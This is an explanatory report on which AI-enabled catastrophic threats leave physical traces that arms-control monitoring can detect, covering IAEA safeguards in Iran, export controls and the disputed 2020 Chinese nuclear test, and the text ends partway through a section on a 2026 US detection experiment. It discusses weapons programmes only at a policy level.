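# Which AI-enabled catastrophic threats leave physical traces that monitoring can detect

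## What a physical signature is, and which steps AI can shorten

AI-enabled catastrophic threats are large-scale harms that artificial intelligence (AI) may make easier to carry out. They range from nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to attacks on computer systems, public opinion and finance, and they differ greatly in how much equipment, material and labour they need. A uranium enrichment plant, which raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 in uranium slightly for reactor fuel or greatly for a bomb, needs large halls of specialised machines, electricity, uranium deliveries and skilled staff. By contrast, one person can write malicious software on an ordinary laptop and send it abroad without a shipment or a licence.

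The difference matters to anyone who hopes to prevent such harms through monitoring. According to the foreword of *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993), by the Office of Technology Assessment, the US Congress's former advisory body on technology, control of these weapons depends on how hard they are to make and how easy the programmes are to detect. AI clearly affects how hard they are to make, but its effect on detection is less obvious and varies a good deal between threats.

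A physical signature is an observable trace that an activity leaves, such as material, heat, sound, a building, a shipment, or a rise in power use. Secret nuclear work, for instance, tends to give off characteristic substances. In 1995 the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that sampling for these substances could greatly improve the detection of undeclared work at known sites and could also help find unknown sites. A physical footprint is everything material that an activity needs, whether or not anyone can observe it. A small laboratory in a rented building has a footprint but may have hardly any signature.

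A chokepoint is a step that every route to a harm must pass through and that someone can watch or block. The standard example is fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium at the core of every nuclear weapon. Plenty of necessary equipment doesn't qualify because it also has legitimate uses. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an essay on what arms control can teach people who want to monitor AI, gives the example of the fermenter, a vessel for growing microbes that can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. If inspectors raised an alarm over every fermenter, most of the alarms would be for breweries.

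### Four things monitoring can do

Catching a weapons programme involves several tasks. Detection means noticing that something is there, identification means establishing what it is, and attribution means establishing who is responsible. Stopping the harm also requires someone to learn enough while there is still time to act.

Monitoring can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could detect underground shocks but could not always identify whether an explosion or an earthquake had caused them. On-site inspections would have helped, but Daley recounts that Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

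Attribution can fail even when the victim knows exactly what happened. Karl Mueller, in a chapter of the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, observes that no state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, but whoever carried out a cyberattack or an act of sabotage might well stay hidden.

Even if monitoring does well on the other questions, it can still fail by detecting a threat too late. Daley imagines an agreement under which states declare their largest AI training runs. He writes that the regime "provides information, not a warning" if monitors discover a forbidden run only after someone has trained the model and copied it.

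### The steps of a weapons effort

*Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), a study from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, divides making a nuclear, biological or chemical weapon into five steps: research and development (called design below), acquisition, production, weaponisation and delivery. Anyone who wants a working weapon must master all five. Each step combines information work, which a person can do at a screen, with material work, which requires handling physical things.

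| Step | Information work | Material work |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Reading the literature, modelling, simulation | Experiments to find out whether the design works |
| Acquisition | Finding suppliers, planning purchases | Obtaining materials, equipment and premises |
| Production | Adjusting and supervising the process | Making enough material, safely and reliably |
| Weaponisation | Designing a device | Building, assembling and testing it |
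| Delivery | Planning and forecasting | Getting a working weapon to its target |

Steps further down the table involve more material work. Design is mostly information work, acquisition involves both kinds, and production is mostly material work. An AI system can search a thousand catalogues in an afternoon, but the goods still have to cross a border, where they may be subject to an export control, a law that requires a licence before listed goods, software or knowledge may leave a country.

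AI can assist directly only where the relevant part of the work already exists as data. It can also help where machines have taken over manual tasks. Bajema and Zarka add that AI can help less directly, through equipment that turns digital instructions into objects, such as 3D printers and DNA synthesisers. They therefore expect AI's help to be uneven. A model can learn about proteins from a vast scientific literature, but there is very little data on turning a living organism into a weapon, because that work has almost no peaceful counterpart.

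How AI can help also differs among nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. For a nuclear programme, AI may improve simulations, component manufacture and the running of an enrichment process, but it cannot supply the uranium or plutonium. In biology, it helps most at the start, with ideas and the design of molecules, and less in later steps because living things are unpredictable. In chemistry, AI can do a good deal to predict the properties of compounds and plan their synthesis, but the older chemical agents already work, so an attacker has little reason to invent new ones. In all three fields, the study emphasises tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain through repetition and cannot fully write down.

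On this account, AI most shortens the steps that never left much of a physical trace, such as reading. A weapons programme still needs a plant, precursor chemicals and a test site, and these still leave signatures.

There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on that. Bajema and Zarka list smaller teams among the economic forces in biology and chemistry, and smaller teams mean fewer people who might be recruited, followed or persuaded to talk. For nuclear weapons, they also list smaller manufacturing sites and the elimination of detectable waste, as AI combines with robotics and 3D printing. Such changes would shrink the signature itself. They treat these as developments to watch and give no case in which they have already defeated monitoring.

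### Telling uses apart, and getting close enough to look

Detecting a facility helps monitors little if they cannot tell what it is for. Almost all the technology at issue is dual-use, meaning it has both peaceful and harmful uses. That label alone does not explain why states inspect some dual-use technologies closely and others not at all, so *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) replaces it with two measures.

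They call the first "distinguishability," which is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on the technology's physical properties, whether military and civilian versions are developed separately, where and how their owners deploy them, and how fast one can be converted into the other. Low distinguishability creates a detection problem because the observer needs more information, and often an inspector on site, to be sure.

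The second measure, integration, is how widely and deeply the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Cheap and widespread technologies score high. High integration creates a disclosure problem, because an inspector who comes to check one thing will see many others. An inspector looking for armed drones at a drone factory could also learn how the country makes commercial drones and how many military drones it could build in a war.

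For long-range rockets, the first measure changed within a few years. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. American intelligence had already located the main Soviet space-launch facilities, so detection was not the difficulty. But the Soviet space and missile programmes shared boosters and launch sites, so the United States asked for inspections, which the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. American negotiators stopped asking for such inspections, and the two sides agreed limits. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this happened because the rockets had become easier to tell apart, and that better satellites had little to do with it.

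Nuclear technology does worse on this measure than one might expect, because the same enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material. This ambiguity is central to the long dispute over Iran. Monitoring is still workable because integration is low. Nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the economy and from most of the armed forces, so a government that lets inspectors in reveals little about its tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal their nuclear know-how, but they raised no wider military objection.

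When a technology is both hard to distinguish and highly integrated, inspectors need to look closely, but the owner has too much to lose by allowing it. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" for arms control, and place cyber weapons, drones and modern biotechnology in it. Chemical technology is a mixed case because armies confine chemical weapons to specialised units, but the civilian chemical industry is tied to most of the economy. During negotiations over the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, companies pressed for limits on inspection to protect their trade secrets.

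The evidence for this scheme is broad but rather coarse. The two researchers assessed 24 technologies, some in more than one period, and scored each one themselves as simply high or low. They count the Biological Weapons Convention, an agreement on a dead-zone technology, as support for their theory because states cannot properly verify it. That is defensible, but counting an apparent counterexample as support makes the theory harder to refute.

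Their verdict on AI is also an extrapolation, because the data set leaves out technologies that merely improve other weapons, which is how they describe AI. They still place AI in the dead zone, both in 2023 and in their chapter for Kreps and colleagues. But one use of a technology may fall outside the dead zone even if the technology as a whole falls inside it. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the verdict for AI in general but make an exception for a project to build superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability, since it would need the largest data centres and identifiable chips. They concede that the exception weakens if developers learn to spread training across many sites.

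The two measures also apply fairly well outside treaties, including to terrorist groups and gangs of fraudsters, which sign none. A company that screens its customers' orders has to tell dangerous buyers from ordinary ones, and it also faces limits on what it may ask and whom it may tell.

Daley argues that better instruments can make the difficulty worse. Analysis that reveals a violation in harmless-looking data will also reveal other secrets, so the inspected party restricts the data. The other side then becomes more doubtful about that party's conduct and demands more access.

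### What experts expected of AI

Who gets AI's help matters as much as which step it shortens, because a large state programme offers more to observe than a small group does. This help is usually called uplift, meaning how much more able a person is to cause harm with an AI system than without one.

Bajema and Zarka spent a year collecting expert judgements on this. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the part of the US Defense Department that deals with weapons of mass destruction, sponsored the work. They began with a literature review and interviews, then ran a survey of about 150 graded and open-ended questions, and then held a workshop. Respondents answered the parts that matched their expertise and interests and could skip questions. Each core nuclear question drew 20 to 42 answers, each biological one 29 to 53, and each chemical one 17 to 34.

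The experts broadly agreed that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser", because it speeds up people who already have skills and resources more than it equips novices. In biology, the greatest uplift went to state programmes and to a middle group, such as scientists who know their subject but not how to weaponise it. In chemistry, it went to people with some training. Rich states can also build their own models on data that nobody else has, while everyone else depends on public systems, whose mistakes a novice may not recognise. Many remarked that someone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably can't act on the answers.

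Respondents saw the largest near-term effects in planning, operational support and disinformation. These are almost entirely information work and leave almost nothing for a sensor or a customs officer to find.

The study has limits as evidence. It collects opinion, for the stated reason that there are few historical cases of AI in weapons programmes to examine. The panel had only seventeen people, most of them from the United States and allied countries, and the published overview reports findings with words like "most" and "a majority" instead of percentages. The overview is also inconsistent about scaling up biological production. The survey summary describes AI and automation as a major uplift for this step, but a later table lists AI's impact on it as limited.

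The study's date is a bigger worry, because it appeared in September 2025, before the models of 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) reports that by May 2026 leading systems could analyse scientific material, write and debug software and help users plan scientific or operational tasks with many steps, though still unevenly. The experts' argument that AI gives unreliable answers is therefore much weaker now. Their argument about tacit knowledge is harder to judge, because a system that can talk a beginner through each failure may replace some of that knowledge, and Bajema and Zarka themselves expected robotics to erode this barrier further. Their argument about the need for materials has weakened least, since better advice about enrichment does not supply uranium.

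Four questions help assess whether monitoring can detect a threat in time. The first is what must physically exist before the harm can happen. If only a laptop is needed, there may be no signature to look for. The second is whether an outsider can distinguish it from innocent activity, which is difficult with both enrichment plants and fermenters, however large they are. The third is whether an observer is allowed close enough to find out, given what else they might see and who has the right to refuse access. The fourth is whether detection comes before the harm. AI can make timely detection harder without changing the signature, because a group that plans faster leaves less time between its first visible purchase and the finished weapon.

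## Making bomb material: Iran's enrichment plants and the nuclear inspectors

A nuclear weapon needs a core in which splitting atoms split others fast enough to cause an explosion. In practice that core is highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and nobody can dig either out of the ground. (Uranium-233 would also work, but it too has to come out of a reactor, and inspectors treat it in the same way.)

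Making either material takes a large effort. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which has almost the same chemistry but weighs about 1% more. A centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder, uses this weight difference to separate them, but one machine achieves very little, so a plant passes uranium gas through hundreds or thousands of them. Plutonium barely exists in nature, so it has to be made from uranium-238 in a reactor. Workers then separate it from the spent fuel, which is so radioactive that they must stay behind thick shielding.

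The degree of enrichment matters because most of the separation is done long before uranium reaches weapons grade. About 140 kg of natural uranium contains 1 kg of uranium-235. At 5% enrichment, typical of reactor fuel, 20 kg contains the same amount. At 60%, less than 2 kg does, and at 90%, the usual level for weapons, just over 1 kg does. Specialists call uranium highly enriched from 20% upwards.

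### How inspectors keep track of it

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, checks that countries' nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The technical measures it uses to do this are called safeguards. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, every member state except the five recognised nuclear powers promises not to make nuclear weapons and to put its nuclear material under these safeguards. In 2014 about 850 people worked in the agency's safeguards department, which covered some 1,300 sites and carried out more than 2,700 inspections and design checks (IAEA, 2015).

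Nuclear inspection starts with bookkeeping. States report their stocks and movements of nuclear material (almost a million entries in 2014), and inspectors compare these records with their own measurements. The two never match perfectly at a plant that handles uranium as gas or powder, because some of the uranium sticks to the pipes and every instrument has some error. Inspectors therefore need a rule for how large a gap should worry them.

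Nuclear inspectors use a measure called the significant quantity, which the IAEA defines as roughly the amount of material for which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of the uranium-235 contained in it. For low-enriched uranium, which needs more enrichment before it could be used in a bomb, it is 75 kg of uranium-235.

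According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June 2026 report on Iran, the country had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% on 13 June 2025. That amount contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or some ten and a half significant quantities at 25 kg each. Iran also had 6,024.4 kg enriched up to 5%, which is almost fourteen times as much uranium but contains at most 301 kg of uranium-235, or four significant quantities at 75 kg each. Both results are upper limits, because "up to 60%" includes uranium enriched slightly less. They are also not a count of bombs, since Iran would still have to turn the material into weapons.

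Inspectors cannot watch every container, so seals and cameras cover the time between visits. In 2014 the agency applied more than 23,000 seals and ran more than 2,600 monitoring and measuring systems. One type of seal contains optical fibres that produce a unique pattern of light. If the pattern has changed when an inspector returns, the inspector knows that someone has interfered. The agency maintains what it calls continuity of knowledge only as long as inspectors can keep returning to make these checks.

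Swipe samples can reveal nuclear material that a country's records leave out. An inspector wipes a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory checks the cloth for minute particles of uranium or plutonium. *Toward Nuclear Disarmament* (Göttsche and Glaser, 2021) describes the method, which the agency has used since the 1990s, as cheap, mature and very effective. In Iran, the agency used it to find uranium at several places that the government had never declared. Ynetnews reported in June 2026 that Iran has given no "technically credible answers" since 2019 about where the material came from or where it is now. Western officials suspect that the traces are further evidence of a secret weapons programme that lasted until 2003. If they are right, the swipes detected the activity well over a decade after it ended.

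Satellite imagery is the only tool that doesn't need the state's permission. The first civilian earth-observation satellite, launched in 1972, could show features about 80 metres across. By 1999, a commercial satellite could show features one metre across. Göttsche and Glaser list several that now reach about 30 centimetres, and note that constellations of small satellites photograph the entire planet daily. They think sharper images are no longer critical, and expect more from frequent coverage and from software that flags changes for analysts to examine. But satellite images show only the outside of a building. They can show a new road, a power line or a lorry, but usually not the lorry's cargo.

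### Iraq, and plants that nobody declared

All these tools work best at places the agency already knows about. Before 1991 the agency concentrated almost entirely on those places, and so missed Iraq's weapons programme.

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear material in the 1980s. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with special powers from the UN Security Council uncovered a secret nuclear weapons effort that employed thousands of people. One branch enriched uranium with huge electromagnets, a method the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned. Iraq had hidden part of the work inside its declared nuclear programme. The IAEA says that safeguards had worked well for declared material but that the agency "was not well-equipped to detect undeclared nuclear material and activities."

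The programme was therefore physically large and produced signatures that someone with the right to look around could have found. But inspectors rarely looked elsewhere and had little legal power to do so. In 1993 the agency began to change both. It could introduce some measures under its existing authority, including swipe samples, satellite images and earlier information about the design of new plants. Others needed a new legal agreement, and in 1997 the agency's board approved a model for one, the Additional Protocol.

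A state that accepts the protocol must tell inspectors about its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, and let them visit. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site at short notice, and can take samples elsewhere when they consider it necessary. The state must also report research that involves no nuclear material and the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment, which helps the agency track equipment as well as uranium. By 2015 the protocol was in force in 126 states, about two-thirds of those with safeguards agreements. It remains voluntary, so the states that cause most concern can stay out.

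Even with the protocol, a hidden centrifuge plant is hard to find. Göttsche and Glaser discuss an extensive study, STR-321, of whether air, water or soil samples from across a region could expose secret nuclear work. Plutonium separation was easier to detect than most other activities, and centrifuge enrichment was the hardest. Air sampling gave the best chance of detection per sample, but a network of sensors could be very expensive, and the results rested on assumptions that the researchers wanted to test further. The protocol allows this kind of sampling, but the board would first have to approve it, and as of 2021 the agency was not using it.

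Plants that separate plutonium release krypton-85, a radioactive gas, and analysts can use weather models to trace a plume back to its likely source. To recognise an unexpected plume, they need to know what the declared plants emit. Better data on those emissions would help, but Göttsche and Glaser report that commercial operators have been reluctant to publish daily or hourly figures.

People, rather than sensors, have often revealed centrifuge plants. An Iranian exile group publicly exposed the enrichment site at Natanz in 2002. In 2009 American, British and French leaders revealed a second plant, which Iran was building inside a mountain at Fordow. Their intelligence services had watched it for some time, and Iran had told the IAEA about it only days before the announcement. Both cases were successes for monitoring in the broad sense, since the plants came to light before Iran had a weapon,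 but they are weaker evidence that inspectors could find such a plant unaided.

### What the agency knew about Iran, and what it lost

Iran signed the Additional Protocol in 2003 and applied it until 2006, but never ratified it. It applied the protocol again under the 2015 nuclear deal, which also limited enrichment to 3.67%. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later exceeded the deal's limits. In February 2021, Iran stopped applying the protocol.

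From then on, the agency could no longer enter the workshops where Iran made and assembled centrifuges, so it lost track of how many machines the country had. It continued to inspect the uranium, and its figures for that remained precise. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% in the June 2025 estimate. The other 8 kg held about 5 kg of uranium-235, roughly a fifth of one significant quantity.

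Iran had also stopped following a rule called modified Code 3.1, under which a state must hand over design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. The older rule normally lets a state wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrives. The IAEA considers the newer rule binding on Iran and says Iran is the only state with significant nuclear activities and a full safeguards agreement that does not follow the rule.

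On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, its fourth. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began a bombing campaign that morning. The United States joined on 22 June, and by the end of the month the agency had withdrawn its staff for their safety.

The inspectors have never seen the plant. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (13 November 2026), the agency still does not know exactly where it is, what condition it is in or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats told Reuters they believe it is in a network of tunnels at Isfahan, though a senior diplomat said its location was unknown. Iran has told the agency that the plant was among the targets of the attacks, but outsiders cannot check this without knowing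 where it is.

The fate of the stockpile is the larger problem. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three operating enrichment plants, but they did not necessarily destroy uranium stored elsewhere. ThePrint reported that in February 2026 the agency confirmed for the first time that Iran had kept uranium enriched to 20% and 60% in the Isfahan tunnels. The tunnels appear to have escaped destruction, and the agency and Western governments believe that most of the material is intact. Commercial satellite images showed regular traffic around the tunnel entrance. The agency asked to enter and inventory the material, but Iran did not agree.

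Inspectors have not confirmed this belief. They normally check highly enriched uranium about once a month, but they have not checked this stock since June 2025. In its June 2026 report, the IAEA could give no information on the stockpile's current "size, composition or whereabouts". The 440.9 kg that officials and journalists still quote is a figure for a single day almost eighteen months ago.

Attempts to restore access have failed so far. In September 2025 the agency and Iran agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspections. Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the board passed another resolution about Iran's programme. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, and satellite images later showed damaged entrance buildings at the Natanz enrichment plant and severe damage to a plant that makes heavy water, a material for certain reactors. In September 2026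 the board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. AP's *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* gives the vote as 23 to 3, with eight abstentions. China and Russia voted against.

By November the agency was asking for less, proposing "technical and gradual measures" to bring inspectors back, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The agency also repeated that it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use. It lacks the evidence to confirm this, which is different from having caught Iran building a bomb.

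### Iran's reasons, and its critics

Iran denies wanting nuclear weapons. Its officials also say enrichment has stopped because of the damage at Natanz and Fordow, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. The IAEA cannot confirm this either.

Iran argues that the attacks caused the breakdown in inspections. In February 2026 it wrote to the agency that normal safeguards had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable". In August its atomic chief insisted that the two sides must first agree a protocol for inspecting sites under wartime conditions, the Iranian state outlet Press TV reported in *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). In November Iran's envoy complained that blaming Iran for the breakdown reversed cause and effect.

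Iran also fears that inspection findings could be used to plan further attacks, and the United States sits on the IAEA's board. In a statement to member states, which Reuters covered in The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, Iran argued that it had no solid guarantee against such use and pointed to an American offer of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme.

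The United States, Britain, France and Germany reject all this. Their joint statement, the UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), acknowledges that safety concerns have affected inspections but says no technical or nuclear safety reason now prevents the agency from returning. They add that no state may ever suspend its safeguards agreement, and that Iran was withholding answers about undeclared material long before it was bombed. In November they called Iran's conduct a "stonewalling strategy".

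Iran's fear of being targeted is credible. Vaynman and Volpe treat nuclear technology as relatively easy to inspect because inspectors learn little about the rest of a country's armed forces. But once a country's nuclear sites are being bombed, the location of a plant or uranium store becomes a military secret. The government then has a strong reason to keep inspectors away even if it is hiding no weapons work, so its refusal is weaker evidence of such work than it would be in peacetime.

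But the fear does not explain everything. Thirteen of Iran's 22 declared facilities were undamaged in the June 2025 strikes, and their locations are already known. Inspectors visited three of them, the units at the Bushehr nuclear power station, in early June 2026, but had no access to the other ten in the months covered by the agency's report. The agency also offered to examine the Isfahan plant's design at an office in Tehran, without a visit to the site, but as of November Iran had not shown inspectors the plans. Iran had also given up the Additional Protocol more than four years before the first strike.

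Iran still cooperates with the agency at Bushehr. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that Iran's atomic energy organisation has worked with the agency to arrange equipment for checking spent fuel there before it goes into dry storage, which is due in early 2027. Safeguards still function in parts of Iran, but they have failed for its uranium stockpile, the material that matters most.

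### Controls on equipment

Export controls aim to stop a country from acquiring nuclear material and plants, while inspectors look for them after the country has acquired them. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and the main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

The members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, now almost fifty governments, keep two lists. One covers goods made specially for nuclear use, such as reactors and centrifuges, which members should generally sell to a state without nuclear weapons only if it accepts IAEA safeguards. The other covers dual-use goods, such as precision machine tools. Members added it in 1992, after the discoveries in Iraq showed how far a weapons programme could get with industrial equipment. The group has no inspectors and is not based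 on a treaty. Each government applies the lists through its own licensing law, and members tell one another when they refuse a sale so that the buyer cannot simply get the goods from another member.

The best-known network to get round these controls belonged to Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had worked in the Dutch enrichment industry in the 1970s. Khan first bought equipment for Pakistan's programme and later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The network relied on middlemen and workshops in countries with weaker controls. In October 2003 Western governments stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, many of them from a factory in Malaysia, which was not a member of the group. Libya gave up its programme two months later.

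The shipment shows that purchases can leave traces even when the buyer avoids official channels. But by then the network had been trading for well over a decade, and Iran had already received designs and parts. Export controls also become less effective once a country learns to build its own centrifuges, because it needs fewer foreign suppliers. That is why it was so damaging for inspectors to lose access to Iran's centrifuge workshops in 2021. If Iran has built centrifuges that they haven't counted, it could install them in a secret plant.

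### What AI could change

Bajema and Zarka expect AI to help with design and plant operation. It could also let a purchasing office deal with more suppliers at once. With this help, a government that already has trained staff and a working plant might save months and avoid some expensive mistakes.

AI also helps monitors. The software that Göttsche and Glaser describe can sort far more satellite images than analysts could examine by eye, and can combine weak signals from several kinds of sensor. Licensing officers could use similar software to compare orders from different countries. But AI can't get inspectors into sites that a government closes to them, and in Iran this lack of access is the main obstacle.

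A country still needs nuclear material to build a bomb, which is reassuring if it is starting from nothing. It is less reassuring if the country already has highly enriched uranium that inspectors cannot see, because it has then finished most of the work that requires large plants. Enriching the uranium further would take far fewer machines than the earlier stages did. Building a device takes a small, specialised team and involves more design and calculation than enrichment does. Any time AI saved on that work would leave other governments less time to notice and respond.

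## Nuclear test explosions: the dispute over June 2020

A country with nuclear material and a bomb design may still want to test a device to learn whether the design works. An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground, and instruments in other countries can record the shaking without the access that inspectors in Iran need. This makes a test one of the easier parts of a weapons programme to detect, unless the explosion is very small. The United States says that China carried out such a test on 22 June 2020.

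The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, whatever their size. It has not yet entered into force, but the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna already runs most of the monitoring network the treaty calls for. As of February 2026, 307 of the 337 planned facilities were working (CTBTO, 2026).

### How the network tells an explosion from an earthquake

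The network has four kinds of station. Seismic stations measure vibrations in the ground and are the main way to detect underground tests. Hydroacoustic stations pick up sound in the sea, where it travels so far that a few stations can cover whole oceans. Infrasound stations detect sound too low for people to hear, which large explosions in the air produce. Radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases.

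Seismologists distinguish explosions from earthquakes mainly by the types of wave they produce. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, producing strong compressional waves, in which the ground moves back and forth along the wave's path. In an earthquake, two masses of rock slide past each other, producing stronger shear waves, in which the ground moves from side to side. Depth also helps, because many earthquakes start far deeper than anyone could place a bomb.

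Seismic signals can't prove that an explosion was nuclear, because a large charge of ordinary explosives shakes the ground similarly. The right mix of radioactive gases would prove it, but gas from an underground test may stay trapped in the rock or leak out so slowly that little reaches a monitoring station. The network recorded a clear seismic signal from North Korea's 2009 test but found no radioactive gas from it.

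The CTBTO says its network can detect nuclear explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. That is roughly 3% of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, which was about 15,000 tonnes according to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026). The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, but North Korea had announced them itself, so nobody had to prove that they were nuclear explosions.

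The detection threshold varies by location, and experts can sometimes detect explosions well below it. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, cites two specialists at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. They wrote in 2020 that recordings of past explosions at a known test site may help analysts detect new ones there with yields of only a few tonnes. But a signal strong enough to detect may still be too weak to identify, which is the problem with the events of June 2020.

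### The accusation and the answers

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020. He said China had used a method that weakens the seismic signal to hide them, and he also accused it of preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons, according to the text in the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026). Liang calls the statement the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations under the test-ban treaty.

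The CTBTO replied the same day that its network had detected no event "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion" at that time. It added that more detailed analysis had not changed this finding. China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, said this showed the accusation was "completely groundless", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China’s Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026). Li also accused the United States of inventing a pretext to resume its tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with others.

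On 17 February, US Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw gave more details, saying that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded an explosion of magnitude 2.75 about 720 km away at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) quotes Yeaw as saying there was "very little possibility" that it was anything else.

In a second statement that day, the CTBTO (2026) said its network had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at 09:18 UTC on 22 June 2020. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and the organisation said it could not confidently assess their cause from these data alone.

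The two CTBTO statements are compatible. The CTBTO first said that nothing on the record looked like a nuclear test, and then said that something had happened that was too small to classify. But the Chinese ambassador had treated the first statement as clearing China, which it did not do. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (Osugi, 2026) says it is unclear why the CTBTO did not mention the two events in its first statement.

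### What the public evidence supports

The most useful independent analysis comes from NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that monitors nuclear tests. Liang quotes its finding that the compressional waves were strong compared with the shear waves, which can indicate an explosion. But NORSAR noted that natural earthquakes can produce the same pattern, particularly when the data come from a single good station, as they did here. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the American claim.

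Osugi reports that NORSAR estimated the size at 3 to 15 tonnes of TNT, at most 3% of the network's threshold. Ben Dando, who heads seismology at NORSAR, gave a rougher figure of perhaps tens of tons in NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*. Both estimates assume an explosion whose signal was not weakened. If China did weaken it, the explosion could have been much larger.

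*China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German foreign policy institute SWP, argues that the two seismic signals fit an explosion followed by an underground collapse, and that the pattern matches neither an earthquake nor a typical mining blast. This is firmer than anything NORSAR or the CTBTO has said. A *Science* news article, excerpted in Law in Action's *Can it Be An Earthquake?*, says that two jolts so close together can also be earthquakes.

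The CTBTO's coordinates for the two events are nearly 60 km apart, and Osugi places both more than 100 km from the test site. If those positions were exact, the second event could not be a collapse caused by the first. They are probably not exact, since NORSAR warned that it could not determine the location precisely. But the same uncertainty weakens the American claim that the event happened at Lop Nur.

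Small tremors are also common in the region. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) searched the network's data for 21 to 23 June with a more sensitive method that compares new signals with recordings of earlier events nearby. The CTBTO's bulletin listed only one event in the area for those days, which Kitov considers too strong to be the alleged test. The new search found 30 events, twelve of them on 22 June. Twenty of the 30 took place between 06:00 and 15:00, which Kitov takes as a hint of mining and other industry. These automatic results still need an analyst's review, and the paper does not single out the 09:18 pair. Even so, the results suggest that a tiny tremor on a given day is not suspicious in itself.

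Satellite images have not settled the dispute either. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared images of the site's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. But the site is large, and a test might have left no visible marks. Other images show new roads, power lines and tunnels built at Lop Nur between 2020 and 2024. SWP notes that similar work is visible at the American and Russian test sites, and states may use such tunnels for experiments that the treaty allows.

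Nobody has publicly reported radioactive material from the event. The United States may have secret evidence, but Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether it did. The head of a Washington advocacy group that supports the treaty said in *The CTBT at 30* (Arms Control Association, October 2026) that the accusation still lacked independent confirmation.

The public evidence is therefore compatible with a small explosion or a small earthquake, and it does not show that any explosion was nuclear. SWP also faults China for not offering a convincing alternative explanation. The complaint is fair, but the missing explanation is weak evidence of a test, because a government may have little to say about a tremor it did not cause. China could help its case by publishing records from its seismic stations closer to Lop Nur.

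### The American experiment of September 2026

On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that maintains American nuclear weapons, set off chemical explosives in a tunnel at the former nuclear test site in Nevada. The NNSA (2026) says the experiment was meant to improve the detection of low-yield nuclear explosions, especially hidden tests like the one the United States says China carried out in 2020.

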